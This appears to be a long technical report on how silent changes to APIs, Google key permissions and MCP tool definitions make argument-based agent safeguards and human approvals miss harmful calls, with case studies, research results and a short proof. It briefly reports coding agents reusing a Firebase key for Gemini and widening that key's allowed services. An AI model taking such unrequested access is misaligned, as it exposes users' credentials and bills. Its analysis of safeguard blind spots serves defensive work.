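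Google at first told Truffle Security that this was intended behaviour. There is a reasonable case for that view, since an unrestricted key had always worked for every API in its project, and Google's instructions for Maps developers were to restrict a key before using it on a live site. On this account, the customer changed the key's access by changing the project, under a rule that had stayed the same.

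Leon replies that the order of events matters, because the developer published the key when doing so was safe and somebody else's later action turned it into a secret. This is the stronger argument, since a person who enables an AI service has no obvious reason to think about a map on the company's website. Google also came to treat the behaviour as a bug and changed it.

### The scan that found 2,863 keys

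To find out how common the problem was, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. PPC Land puts that edition at 2.29 billion pages. A string in the right format may be a dead or restricted key, so Truffle Security tested keys by requesting Gemini's list of models, as Willison (2026) notes. A successful response shows that a key works for Gemini, and the test doesn't require opening the owner's files or running a model.

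The search found 2,863 working keys. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and nothing on that page used AI.

The true number of exposed keys was probably higher, because the archive doesn't cover the whole web or the code inside phone apps. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that another company, Quokka, found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps. Quokka counted all Google keys, including any that couldn't call Gemini, so its figure isn't comparable with Truffle Security's.

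### An agent that publishes a page with a map

Suppose a shop uses an agent to keep its website up to date. The agent's `publish_page` tool takes a page's address and HTML. The HTML for the "Find us" page includes a map and its API key. The developer has added a rule that blocks any page containing a password or secret key, except for strings that begin with `AIza`, because Google says they can be public.

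The agent republishes the page every time the opening hours change. The table shows what a stranger could do with the key, assuming Google hasn't detected it and blocked it individually:

| Services the key may call | Gemini API in the project | What a stranger can do with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Off | Use Maps at the shop's expense |
| Any | On, before 19 June 2026 | Also use Gemini at the shop's expense and download its files |
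| Any | On, since 19 June 2026 | Use Maps, but not Gemini |
| Maps only | On | Use Maps, but not Gemini |
| Maps and Gemini | On | Use both, for as long as Gemini accepts this type of key |

The rule allows the page in every row. The key is the same string throughout, and the call does not include the key's list of permitted services or the project's settings. Removing the exception would not help much, because the rule would then block every page with a map.

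Even the first row carries some risk. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) points out that anyone can copy a Maps key and use it at the owner's expense. An owner can restrict a key to one website, but a script can fake the header that Google checks. Still, a key that can only load maps doesn't let a stranger read the shop's files.

The agent may also enable Gemini itself. If the owner asks it to add a chatbot to the website, it might call a tool such as `enable_service` with the project's name and "Gemini API". That call contains no key and publishes nothing, but before June 2026 it would have turned every unrestricted key on the shop's existing pages into a Gemini credential. A rule on `publish_page` could not have prevented this, because the agent had published those pages long before.

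Unlike most of the other changes, enabling Gemini altered the consequences of calls that the agent had made months or years earlier. When Buttondown changed its default, for example, newsletters that had already gone out stayed as they were.

Coding agents can also create the problem directly. Abbi Labs, which sells a scanner for such mistakes, describes agents that find the Firebase key in an app's settings, reuse it for Gemini and add Gemini to the key's list of allowed services. It gives no figures on how often this happens.

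### Harm that depends on a third party

Unlike a calendar email, which reaches the guests without anyone else having to act, a published key does no damage until somebody finds and uses it. The shop might have time to replace the key before then, but it gets no sign that anything is wrong, because the map works, the page looks the same, and the bill stays normal.

When The Hacker News covered the investigation in February, it was unclear whether anyone had exploited the problem, but later reports suggest that people have. TechRadar's *Google API keys give attackers unauthorized Gemini AI access* describes research by the security company CloudSEK, which traced developers' heavy losses to public keys that had gained access to Gemini.

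The most detailed account is a customer's post on Google's developer forum, zanbezi's *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*. The customer had used a Firebase project for over a year only for user sign-in, and then enabled an AI feature. According to the post, automated Gemini requests began shortly afterwards and cost more than 54,000 euros overnight. The post's title attributes them to an unrestricted browser key. The customer had set a budget alert at 80 euros, but it arrived hours late. The reported cost was about 28,000 euros by the time anyone reacted, and it kept rising because Google's cost reports were also late. Google refused to reduce the bill, classing the charges as valid because they came from the customer's project.

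Other reports are harder to assess. The Hacker News cites a Reddit user who claimed charges of $82,314.44 over two days in February, up from a usual $180 a month. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) repeats a developer's claim of a million-dollar bill. Nobody has independently confirmed these figures, and a thief could have taken some of the keys from a private file or a code repository instead of a web page.

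The owner has to replace the key even after taking down the page, because copies may survive in archives such as the one Truffle Security searched. But when researchers at the security company Aikido deleted Google keys in ten trials, the keys went on working for between 8 and 23 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Experts find Google API keys are still usable*. At zanbezi's average rate of about 4,150 euros an hour, 23 minutes would cost nearly 1,600 euros.

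Logan Kilpatrick of Google replied to zanbezi that customers on the lowest paid tier now have a default limit of 250 dollars a month, and that any customer can set a lower limit for a project. The limits take effect about ten minutes late, so at the rate zanbezi was being charged, the bill could exceed the limit by around 700 euros, a far smaller loss than zanbezi's. The limit works regardless of how the thief got the key.

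### Google's response

Google took about seven months from the first report to close the main route:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Truffle Security reports the problem to Google |
| 25 November 2025 | Google replies that the behaviour is intended |
| 2 December 2025 | Google reclassifies it as a bug after seeing examples from its own websites |
| 12 December 2025 | Google shares a plan and has begun to block exposed keys from Gemini |
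| 25 February 2026 | Truffle Security publishes its findings, with the underlying cause still unfixed |
| 7 May 2026 | Google starts blocking unrestricted keys that have been unused for a long time |
| 19 June 2026 | The Gemini API stops accepting any unrestricted key |

Since the June change, an unrestricted Maps key no longer gains access when someone enables Gemini. The Cloud console also no longer creates entirely unrestricted keys, according to Yankulin's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*. Google AI Studio, the website where developers get Gemini keys, now issues "auth keys", which belong to a specific service account and work only for Gemini by default.

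Some older keys may still be exposed. According to Google's Gemini documentation, keys with explicit restrictions continue to work, including any key whose list of allowed APIs includes Gemini. Google itself may have added Gemini to some of those lists. In May 2024, it added restrictions to the unrestricted keys that Firebase had created automatically, allowing each one to call the Firebase services and every other API then enabled in its project. If a project already had Gemini enabled, its public browser key presumably kept that access, and the June change would not have removed it.

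Google's instructions for fixing a rejected key could also cause trouble. In its forum announcement, Google (2026) tells customers with unrestricted keys to restrict them to the Gemini API or create new ones. Restricting the key is fine if only a private server uses it. But if the shop's chatbot and map share the key, an agent that restricts it to Gemini will break the map and leave a working Gemini credential in the public page. For shared keys, Google's longer documentation tells customers to remove Gemini from the old key's allowed APIs and create a new key for the chatbot.

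Google planned to close the remaining gap in September 2026 by rejecting all standard keys, the older type. It is unclear whether it has done so. A copy of the documentation from early September still describes the cut-off as upcoming, and Abbi Labs' guide, updated on 29 November, mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys. Google's Firebase documentation still says developers can include Firebase keys in their code, but now warns them never to let a public key call Gemini.

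## When the tool definition between agent and service changes

Knight's flag and Google's keys changed meaning inside the systems that acted on them. An agent that uses MCP also depends on the tool definition, which the MCP server's maintainers can change separately from the underlying service. They can change the definition after the model has read it, or the service can change without an update to the definition.

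### How an MCP server presents its tools

The program that runs the agent, called the host, sends the MCP server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tool definitions, and the host passes them to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the host sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. If its tools change, the server can notify the host with `notifications/tools/list_changed`. This message doesn't include the changes, so the host has to request the list again to find them.

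Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary call doesn't identify the tool definition the model read before writing the arguments, or the version of the server that should carry out the call. MCP's version numbers apply to the protocol, not to individual tools.

A definition can also include annotations, which are labels describing how the tool behaves. Two of them matter most for safeguards:

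| Annotation | If true | If false | If omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | The tool may change something | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | The tool only adds things | True |

The second annotation applies only to tools that aren't read-only. The last column gives the defaults from the protocol's 2025 revisions, which the July 2026 revision may have changed. These defaults are cautious, because a host that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might delete something.

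*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the specification treats these labels as untrusted. Even an accurate label covers few of the effects described in the earlier sections. Both labels describe the tool as a whole, whatever arguments a call contains. Sending a newsletter or creating a public web page deletes nothing, so a supplier could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false. If the default for new web pages then changed from private to public, both labels would still be correct.

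### A definition that changes while a call waits

Suppose a user asks an agent to create a GitHub repository for code that nobody else should see yet. The agent calls `create_repository` on GitHub's MCP server and supplies only a name. Under version 1.3.0 of the server, this call creates a public repository. GitHub changed the default in June 2026, and under version 1.4.0 the same call creates a private one. The tool definition changed too, so a model that has read the new definition can correctly omit the `private` parameter.

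GitHub's change made the call safer, but the agent benefits only if version 1.4.0 also carries out the call. If an operator rolls the server back to version 1.3.0 because of an unrelated fault while the call is waiting for a person's approval, the older server will create a public repository once the person approves.

Kim and Kang ran both released versions with a local recorder in place of GitHub and confirmed that, given the same call, the old version requested a public repository and the new version requested a private one. When the call included `private: true`, both versions requested a private repository. Kim and Kang then put two old and two new copies of the server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests across several machines. Whenever a call written for the new version reached an old copy, that copy requested a public repository, so the effect depended on which machine handled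 the call, as it had at Knight.

To test the full path from model to effect, the researchers built an artificial tool that used a safe default recipient if a call named none. The model GPT-5.6 Sol read this definition and wrote a call with no arguments. While the call waited for permission, the tool's definition changed to a different default recipient. The server notified the host of the change, but the host kept the existing call. All 12 calls held this way used the new recipient. In six control runs, where the definition stayed the same or changed compatibly, the calls had their original effect. In two runs with stricter settings, the host stopped the call.

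The notification can prompt the host to fetch the new definition for later calls, but the host also has to review any call the model wrote under the old one.

### A service that changes behind the same definition

Two of the servers in the same study changed their behaviour without changing the relevant part of the definition. In the reference Git server, the older release of the `git_diff` tool, which compares versions of code, treated an argument that began with a dash as an option for Git, so a call that should only have displayed differences could create a file. In DBHub, which connects agents to databases, an older release let a particular call change the database even in read-only mode.

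| Server and versions | Call | Older version | Newer version | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 | `private` omitted | Asks for a public repository | Asks for a private one | Changed |
| Azure, beta 31 and beta 32 | Network setting omitted | Asks for public network access | Asks for none | Changed |
| Git, 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18 | Same arguments | Creates a file | Rejects the call | Same |
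| DBHub, 0.22.2 and 0.22.6 | Same arguments, read-only mode | Changes the database | Rejects the call | Same |

All four updates made the call safer, so the danger is that a call written for the newer version may reach the older one, for example after a rollback. For Git and DBHub, neither fetching the definition again nor checking it against a stored fingerprint would reveal the change.

A call's result can also change for reasons unrelated to the server's version. Kim and Kang had a model request the task list from OpenClaw, a program for running agents. The model wrote the call, which had no arguments, in an empty session. After a reconnection, the same call went to another session and returned a task from there. The test involved two releases of OpenClaw, but their tool definitions were identical, and the researchers attribute the result to the change of session.

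The experiments show that the same arguments can have different effects when sent to different versions of a released MCP server. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose versions on either side of a known change. The test with a hosted model and a pending approval used an artificial tool, and the GitHub and Azure tests recorded requests without creating anything on those services.

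Chen, Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on how often tools change. They sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks, keeping each server's version fixed. Seven tools began to give different responses, three of them after the researchers reinstalled the same version. A different response doesn't necessarily mean a different effect, since a search tool may have found newer results. A tool could also start sending copies of its data elsewhere while its responses stayed the same.

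A host that checks each call against an approved record of the tool has a similar limitation. *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes such a check, which detects a changed name, an invalid argument or a newly declared side effect. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a tool keeps its name, schema and read-only label while the system behind it starts writing records, and the call still passes.

### Agents on servers with altered definitions

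Most research on changing tools measures whether agents still complete their tasks. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. The researchers first examined the release histories of 515 real MCP servers and found that 32.5% of the original tools had been modified by the latest version and 22.1% had been withdrawn. They then selected 123 servers, with 1,272 tools, and had a language model rewrite their code.

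The model could choose from 11 kinds of change, which the researchers call mutation operators:

| Level | Operators | Average effect on the score, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool | −0.96 |
| | Add a tool and revise related descriptions | −0.90 |
| | Remove a tool | −0.13 |
| | Replace a tool | +0.10 |
| Parameter | Remove parameters | +0.08 |
| | Add optional parameters, change constraints, or revise parameters and description together | Not given |
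| Description | Revise the tool's description | −0.81 |
| | Revise the parameters' descriptions, or both kinds | Not given |

The model applied one operator per round. Twelve language models attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, then again after three rounds and after five. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled the task. If several operators had affected a server, the researchers divided the change in score equally among them, so the figures for individual operators are rough.

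| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Among the three strongest models, planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, while badly formed calls didn't increase significantly. In one task, for example, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. On the original server, it searched by city and found them all. When a revised parameter description suggested looking up station codes first, the agent did so, then searched only between two stations, and its score fell from full marks to 5.

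In that example, the agent wrote different arguments because the definition had changed. The researchers had told the rewriting model to preserve each tool's original functions, and they checked the result with automatically generated tests. For example, the price filter that the model added to the train search was optional, so a search without it should have worked as before. The scores therefore measure how well agents use altered definitions, not what happens when an old call has a new effect.

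It is also uncertain whether real updates make tasks harder. Liu and colleagues ran 86 tasks on 50 older published versions of the servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, and both Claude models also did worse on the older ones. The real updates may therefore have made the tools easier to use, although the researchers present the results as confirmation that the simulated problems occur in practice.

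### Tool definitions that change only in form

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) deliberately kept the meaning of each tool fixed. Their main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 examples from DICE-BENCH and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), both existing benchmarks. In DICE-BENCH, the details of a request are spread across a conversation between several people, while in the BFCL examples the model writes a single round of calls.

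The researchers changed the definitions by adding outdated examples to descriptions, renaming parameters, and adding tools that resembled the correct one. On DICE-BENCH they also tested each change separately:

| Change to the definitions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Parameters only | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Extra tools only | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

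Extra tools caused most of the drop in performance, as they did in MCPEvol-Bench. Altered descriptions had little effect in this study but lowered scores by 0.81 points on MCPEvol-Bench. One possible reason is that an altered description can redirect a plan with many steps, while most of the examples in this study needed only one call.

The researchers also tested a repair method. A program checks whether the call names an available tool and contains the required fields. If it doesn't, the model gets a list of the errors and tries again. With all three changes in place, the repair method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. Asking the model again without listing the errors helped much less.

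The repair worked well because most of the failures were visible in the call. On BFCL, the model got 45 calls right before the changes and wrong afterwards, and all 45 of the wrong calls were invalid or incomplete. On DICE-BENCH, 20 of 22 were. The GitHub call that omits `private` is valid and complete under both versions of the server, so the program would find nothing to repair.

Both studies also leave out what an agent remembers. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same update can affect two users differently if one user's agent has stored procedures for the old API. Such an agent might keep omitting an argument because that was safe when it learned the procedure. The paper examined 15 agent benchmarks and found none that applied one fixed change to agents with different stored histories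 and followed its effects through the agents' other components.

### Repairs that pass their tests

After an API changes, somebody may ask a language model to repair the wrapper or other code that calls it. A wrong repair can run without an error. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests would miss such a repair in *Accepted but Wrong*.

The researchers built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite, plus a few unchanged controls. In Node.js, for example, a default buffer size grew eightfold, which changed the size of the pieces a program uploaded. In each task, a short program had to keep working after an upgrade. In the main experiments, a repair was a choice among prepared code fragments, so the researchers could check every possible repair against hidden tests.

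The next table shows the share of wrong repairs that passed the visible tests. Here, a "silent" change lets calls succeed but alters their results, while an "explicit" change causes an error.

| Inputs in the visible tests | All changes | Silent changes | Explicit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| Plus one unusual input based on the release note | 6.5% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
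| Plus up to three inputs written by a language model | 7.0% | 9.1% | 5.5% |

Testing repairs on typical inputs was least useful for silent changes, where more than half of the wrong repairs passed. A single input aimed at the documented change caught most of them. For Stripe's move to flexible billing, such an input would be a mid-month plan change.

The language model that wrote test inputs saw the release note but not the program or the hidden tests. It also had to mark any input for which the old result was no longer required. It marked 35 of its 176 inputs, wrongly including many that exposed the change. When the researchers left out the marked inputs, the share of wrong repairs that passed rose from 7.0% to 15.7%.

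The low rates also depend on the kind of wrong repairs tested. When the researchers added wrong programs that matched the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of those still passed with the unusual input included. In a smaller experiment where models wrote whole programs, the unusual input reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5.6-luna, which wrote few wrong programs, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

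These tests checked a program's output and the files it left behind. They would have missed an email that a remote service sent because of a new default, unless the service reported it in the output.

### Whether agents notice a wrong result

An agent might still notice from a tool's response that something is wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment on this, Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026). Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings such as file systems and travel bookings, in 1,920 trials total. In most trials, the experimental software introduced one fault. It either returned an error, such as a timeout or a rejected parameter name, or let the call succeed but returned a plausible wrong value, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

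Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% may not reflect real detection. In a test on two of the models, an instruction to check every result made almost no difference. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts from the same families.

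An agent can notice wrong values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank can hold. Kraishan changed only what the tool returned, so the action still had its normal effect. After a silent change to a service, the response may be accurate while the action has a different effect, as when Railway returns `true` for a deleted volume. An agent would miss such a change even if it checked every returned value perfectly.

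## Why a check on the written arguments misses these changes

Kraishan's agents could at least inspect what a tool returned, but a safeguard that checks only a call's arguments decides before the call is sent. In the earlier examples, such safeguards gave the same verdict on a call before and after its effect changed. A short proof shows that no safeguard of this kind could have been right both times.

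### The argument

Four things determine the effect of a call:

- *x* is the request as the model wrote it, meaning the tool's name and the arguments.
- *v* is how the service behaves, including whatever the wrapper and client library add on the way.
- *c* is the caller's settings, such as the API version attached to a key.
- *s* is the current state, such as the billing mode of an existing subscription.

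The effect is then

*e* = *f*(*x*, *v*, *c*, *s*).

An argument-keyed safeguard is a function *R*(*x*) that returns "allow" or "block". Suppose a call *x* is harmless while the service behaves as *v*₁ but harmful (meaning the user would have wanted the rule to block it) once the service behaves as *v*₂, with the same settings and state. *R* returns the same verdict both times because its only input, *x*, is the same. The rule is therefore wrong under *v*₂ if it allows the call, and wrong under *v*₁ if it blocks it.

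In the booking example, *x* is a call to `book_room` with a room and a start time. The call emails nobody under *v*₁ and forty people under *v*₂. A developer can add more patterns to the rule, or replace it with a language model that judges the call, but the result still depends only on *x*. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. A rule that blocks this call with probability *p* is wrong with probability *p* under *v*₁ and 1 − *p* under *v*₂, and these error probabilities always add up to 1.

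The same proof works if *c* or *s* changes and *v* doesn't. The shop's newsletter request had different effects with two Buttondown keys, which is a difference in *c*. The Stripe downgrade request produced a credit for one customer but not another because their subscriptions had different billing modes, which is a difference in *s*.

The argument applies only to calls that are harmless in one situation and harmful in another. It is hard to know which calls will stay harmless. Buttondown's `status: "draft"` has stayed harmless so far, but Google Calendar's `sendNotifications=false` probably looked just as dependable before October 2018.

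Some services may treat an explicit value as if it had been left out. Google's *Field behavior documentation*, which covers services built with its protocol buffers data format, says that in most cases a value such as `false` or 0 can't be distinguished from a missing one. If the booking service worked this way and changed its default to notifying everyone, a call with `notify: false` could email the whole floor too.

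A rule can also take the tool definition, *d*, as an input, which makes it a function *R*(*x*, *d*). This helps only if the definition differs between *v*₁ and *v*₂. For the Git and DBHub servers that Kim and Kang tested, the relevant part of the definition was the same in both releases, so the proof still holds. It usually holds for account settings too, since a supplier normally gives every customer the same definition. Even when the definition does change, the rule needs a way to determine what the new wording means for the call. A rule that blocks the tool after any edit will often stop harmless calls, because suppliers also edit definitions to fix typos and add examples.

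### Two hundred test calls

In this invented example, a company's agent stores confidential documents with a file service by calling `upload_file`. The tool has an optional `visibility` argument, which can be "private" or "public", and the service keeps a file private if the call omits the argument. Every public upload would be harmful, so the developer writes a rule that blocks any call containing `visibility: "public"` and allows the rest.

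The developer tests the rule on 200 calls. The service then changes its default to public.

| `visibility` in the call | Calls | Verdict | Effect if the call goes through, before the change | Effect if the call goes through, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "private" | 100 | Allow | Private file | Private file |
| Omitted | 60 | Allow | Private file | Public file |
| "public" | 40 | Block | Public file | Public file |

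The miss rate is the share of harmful calls that the rule allows. Before the change, 40 calls were harmful and the rule blocked all of them:

0 / 40 = 0%

After the change, 100 calls are harmful, and the rule allows the 60 that omit the argument:

60 / (40 + 60) = 60%

Of the 160 calls that the rule allows, 60, or 37.5%, now publish a confidential file. All 200 verdicts are the same as before.

Running the test again may not reveal the problem. The developer probably saved the expected verdict for each call, and marked the 60 calls without a `visibility` as harmless because they were harmless at the time. The rule still matches all 200 saved verdicts, so it gets a perfect score even after it starts letting confidential files through. To find the fault, the developer would have to upload the files again and look at who can open them.

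A stricter rule could allow only calls that include `visibility: "private"`. It would make no errors after the change, but before the change it would have blocked 60 harmless uploads. A rule that allowed 25 of the 60 calls because of the folder they named and blocked the other 35 would make 35 errors before the change and 25 after. Any rule that reads only the arguments makes 60 errors on these calls across the two periods, because each call it blocks is a needless block before the change and each call it allows is a leak afterward.

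A change to a safer default reverses the order in which the errors occur. Suppose the service had first made files public by default and later switched to private, as GitHub's MCP server did with new repositories. The developer's original rule would have missed 60 uploads before the change and none afterwards, while the stricter rule would have been right until the change and then started blocking harmless calls.

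The miss rate also depends on how the agent writes its calls. If *k* calls ask for a public file and *m* omit the argument, the rate after the change is *m* / (*m* + *k*). For an agent that never asks for a public file, *k* is zero, so the rule would miss every harmful call. Such an agent would have made no harmful calls before the change, so the developer would have had no earlier reason to doubt the rule.

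The miss rate is lower during a gradual rollout, like the one at Knight. If the provider has updated one server in eight and spreads the calls evenly, about 7.5 of the 60 uploads would become public, and the miss rate would be roughly 16%.

### Blocking every write call

Blocking every write call, meaning every call that changes something, would reduce the miss rate in the example to zero whatever the default was. It would also stop the agent from uploading any files, including the 160 that were safe to upload before the change.

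In practice, a cautious developer would have the agent ask a person. Suppose each question takes 30 seconds of someone's time at 60 dollars an hour, which comes to 50 cents. If the agent makes these 200 calls every day, the questions take 100 minutes and cost 100 dollars a day. Overnight work would also have to wait until morning.

A person who sees only the tool's name and arguments has the same information as the rule, so the proof applies to them too. A request to upload `prices.pdf` doesn't show that the service changed its default last night. Asking the person helps only if they know more, for example because they check the service's current default before answering. After a few weeks of harmless uploads, many people would probably stop checking.

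If this person does keep checking and catches every bad upload, whether the questions are worth 100 dollars a day depends on how often defaults change and how much a leak costs. Suppose the default changes for the worse once in 1,000 working days, and without the questions the team would take five days to notice. Each change would expose 60 files a day for five days, or 300 files, which averages 0.3 files per working day.

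| Average cost of an exposed file | Expected loss per day without questions | Cost of asking about all 200 calls | Cost of asking about the 60 that omit `visibility` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | 15 dollars | 100 dollars | 30 dollars |
| 200 dollars | 60 dollars | 100 dollars | 30 dollars |
| 500 dollars | 150 dollars | 100 dollars | 30 dollars |

Asking about every call pays only if an exposed file costs more than about 333 dollars. Asking about only the 60 calls that omit `visibility` pays if that cost is at least 100 dollars, but the developer has to know in advance to watch that argument. If the service instead added a new `notify` field, all 200 calls would omit it.

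A question is generally worth asking if *q* × *h* > *a*, where *q* is the chance that the call would otherwise do harm, *h* is the severity of that harm, and *a* is the burden of the question. Rare calls with irreversible effects pass this test easily. An agent that deletes a customer database once a quarter would ask only four questions a year, and PocketOS would certainly have preferred a question to the deletion. An agent that saves hundreds of newsletter drafts a day shouldn't ask each time, provided that they really are drafts.

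Blocking all writes also misses some effects. Somebody has to decide which calls count as writes, and that decision can go out of date. The old `git_diff` tool was supposed to display differences but could create a file. Other effects happen without any new call to block. Stripe's *API のアップグレード*, the Japanese edition of its upgrade guide, explains that automatic billing operations, such as creating the invoice for a new subscription period, follow the account's default API version. If a business upgrades that version, Stripe may handle invoices differently for subscriptions that an agent created months earlier.

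### What providers count as a breaking change

A developer could rewrite a rule in time if the provider warned them about every change in what an API call does. Whether the provider warns them depends largely on which changes it classes as breaking. Google's *Backwards compatibility*, part of an API design guide, has the strictest definition of the four documents compared here. The others are HubSpot's list of breaking changes, Stripe's upgrade guide and *Breaking Changes* from Fullstory, a company that records how people use websites.

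| Provider | New optional input | Changed default | What follows if a change is breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Compatible if old requests keep their old behaviour | Breaking | A new major version |
| HubSpot | Compatible | Only the default sort order is on the list | Normally 90 days' notice |
| Fullstory | Compatible | Not on the list | A new major version |
| Stripe | Compatible | Missing from the list of compatible changes | A new API version |

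Under Google's guide, for example, a service that records a book as fiction when the caller leaves out the genre must not start recording such books as non-fiction within the same major version. The rule covers only static defaults, so a value that the service works out for each resource, such as an IP address, is exempt. For behaviour in general, the test is whether old code still gets what "most reasonable developers would expect", which takes judgement, according to the guide. The guide's changelog begins in December 2019, more than a year after Google Calendar narrowed the meaning of "Don't send", so the Calendar team may not have had this text to follow.

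HubSpot's list is closer to a list of changes that make programs fail, including removing a field, adding a required one and making validation stricter. The new check on pipelines that are in use makes validation stricter, so HubSpot announced it as breaking. The opposite change, relaxing validation, isn't on the list, but it would be much more dangerous here because a request that HubSpot used to refuse would start to delete a pipeline full of deals.

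Fullstory comes closest to addressing the concerns of someone running an agent. It requires a new major version if, for example, a DELETE request that used to perform a soft delete now removes the data permanently. Railway made the opposite change. But Fullstory also treats a new required field as compatible if the field has a default value, and in its list it sets no condition on what that value does. An old request would then succeed with a value the request's author never saw.

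*Breaking changes in JSON APIs*, an essay based mostly on experience with Stripe's API, explains why defaults need particular care. If a payment request names no payment methods, Stripe fills in "card". Adding a second method to that default would change what the API does even if the business's own code stayed the same. The essay concludes that most changes to defaults are incompatible, and advises providers to offer few of them.

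Stripe has since replaced this fixed default in a new API version, 2023-08-16. Under that version, a payment request that names no methods accepts whichever ones the business has enabled in its Dashboard, according to Stripe's list of past versions. If a colleague enables another payment method there, that changes what the agent's next request offers customers, even though the text of the request stays the same.

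Other providers differ on which changes count as breaking. Narrative, a data company, classes a change to an endpoint's default behaviour as breaking. *Backward compatibility and API updates*, from the customer-support software maker Help Scout, classes a change to the default page length for long lists as compatible. Google warns in its guide about a similar case, in which a provider starts splitting a list into pages and old programs mistake the first page for the whole list.

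A change in default page length can cause harm because an agent may act on what it reads. Suppose an agent fetches a list of 80 paying customers and deletes every account that isn't on it. If the default page length falls from 100 entries to 50, the agent could delete the accounts of 30 paying customers. A rule that checked the arguments of the delete calls wouldn't catch the error, because the calls would be correctly formed and the account numbers valid.

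*IPA-116*, MongoDB's standard for its own APIs, forbids changing defaults but lets developers change the underlying logic within a version, even if the results differ, as long as the response keeps its shape. Railway's `true` response kept its shape when deletion became recoverable. The standard tells developers to consider changes in behaviour separately, and notes that finding out how many customers they affect often takes intensive data analysis. A provider can check automatically whether a field has disappeared, but not whether customers relied on an email not going out.

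Apideck offers one API for many business applications. Its *API Versioning & Breaking Changes* classes a change in behaviour as breaking even if the schema stays the same. Apideck announces these changes in its changelog, because a comparison of schemas wouldn't find them, and gives customers six months' notice. However, customers can't pin a version, and when Apideck changes what deletion does, it doesn't run the old and new behaviour side by side. Everyone switches on the published date, so an agent could send the same delete request on two consecutive days and get different effects.

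### New optional inputs and pinned versions

All the policies in the table let a provider add an optional input without treating it as a breaking change. Google and Kubernetes also require that old requests work as before. HubSpot, Fullstory and Stripe don't include this condition in their lists, though they may assume it, and Stripe met it when it introduced billing modes. The fictional booking service could add an optional `notify` input that defaulted to everybody, and the change would still count as non-breaking under the wording of all three lists.

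Version pinning often gives no protection against such an addition. According to GitHub's *API Versions*, GitHub puts breaking changes into a new dated version but makes additive ones, including optional parameters, available in every version it supports. A program pinned to the version from November 2022 therefore gets optional parameters that GitHub adds in 2026. Pinning fixes only the part of *v* that the provider has chosen to version. Changed defaults are on neither GitHub's list of breaking changes nor its list of additive ones, so a developer can't tell from the page whether pinning would protect against them.

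GitHub's policy also shows why naming a version is still worthwhile. Support for the November 2022 version ends on 10 March 2028. After that, a request that names it will get an error, and somebody will have to update the program. A request that names no version will instead move to the next oldest version GitHub supports, and GitHub warns that the request's behaviour may change.

Stripe's practice has changed. *Breaking changes in JSON APIs* says that existing users get compatible changes immediately. Stripe introduced monthly releases in September 2024, and *APacIa*, a blog post on the announcement, interprets this to mean that compatible changes now wait for a monthly release. If so, a caller pinned to an older version might not get a new optional input until it upgrades.

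The client library can change separately from the API. Stripe allows a patch, the smallest kind of library update, to change behaviour if the documented types and parameters stay the same. Its example is a fix for a bug that listed file uploads incorrectly. Many teams install patches automatically. A fix is usually welcome, but a rule's author may have unknowingly tested the rule against the faulty behaviour.

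Versioning and notice are separate matters, and providers often make additions without notice. Under the *Policy* of Wati, a messaging service, adding optional parameters is a non-breaking change, which Wati will not announce in advance. Wati promises at least 60 days' notice of major changes to API behaviour, with rare exceptions. Microsoft's *Breaking changes*, which covers one of its reporting APIs, also classes a new non-mandatory field as non-breaking. Microsoft runs the old and new versions together for 60 days after a breaking change, but reserves the right to fix bugs and make adjustments for legal reasons without early notice.

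Even a timely announcement may not reach the person who wrote the agent's rules. Microsoft sends its notices to users whose accounts have access to the API. If an agent reaches a service through another company's wrapper, the wrapper's developer may get the notice instead.

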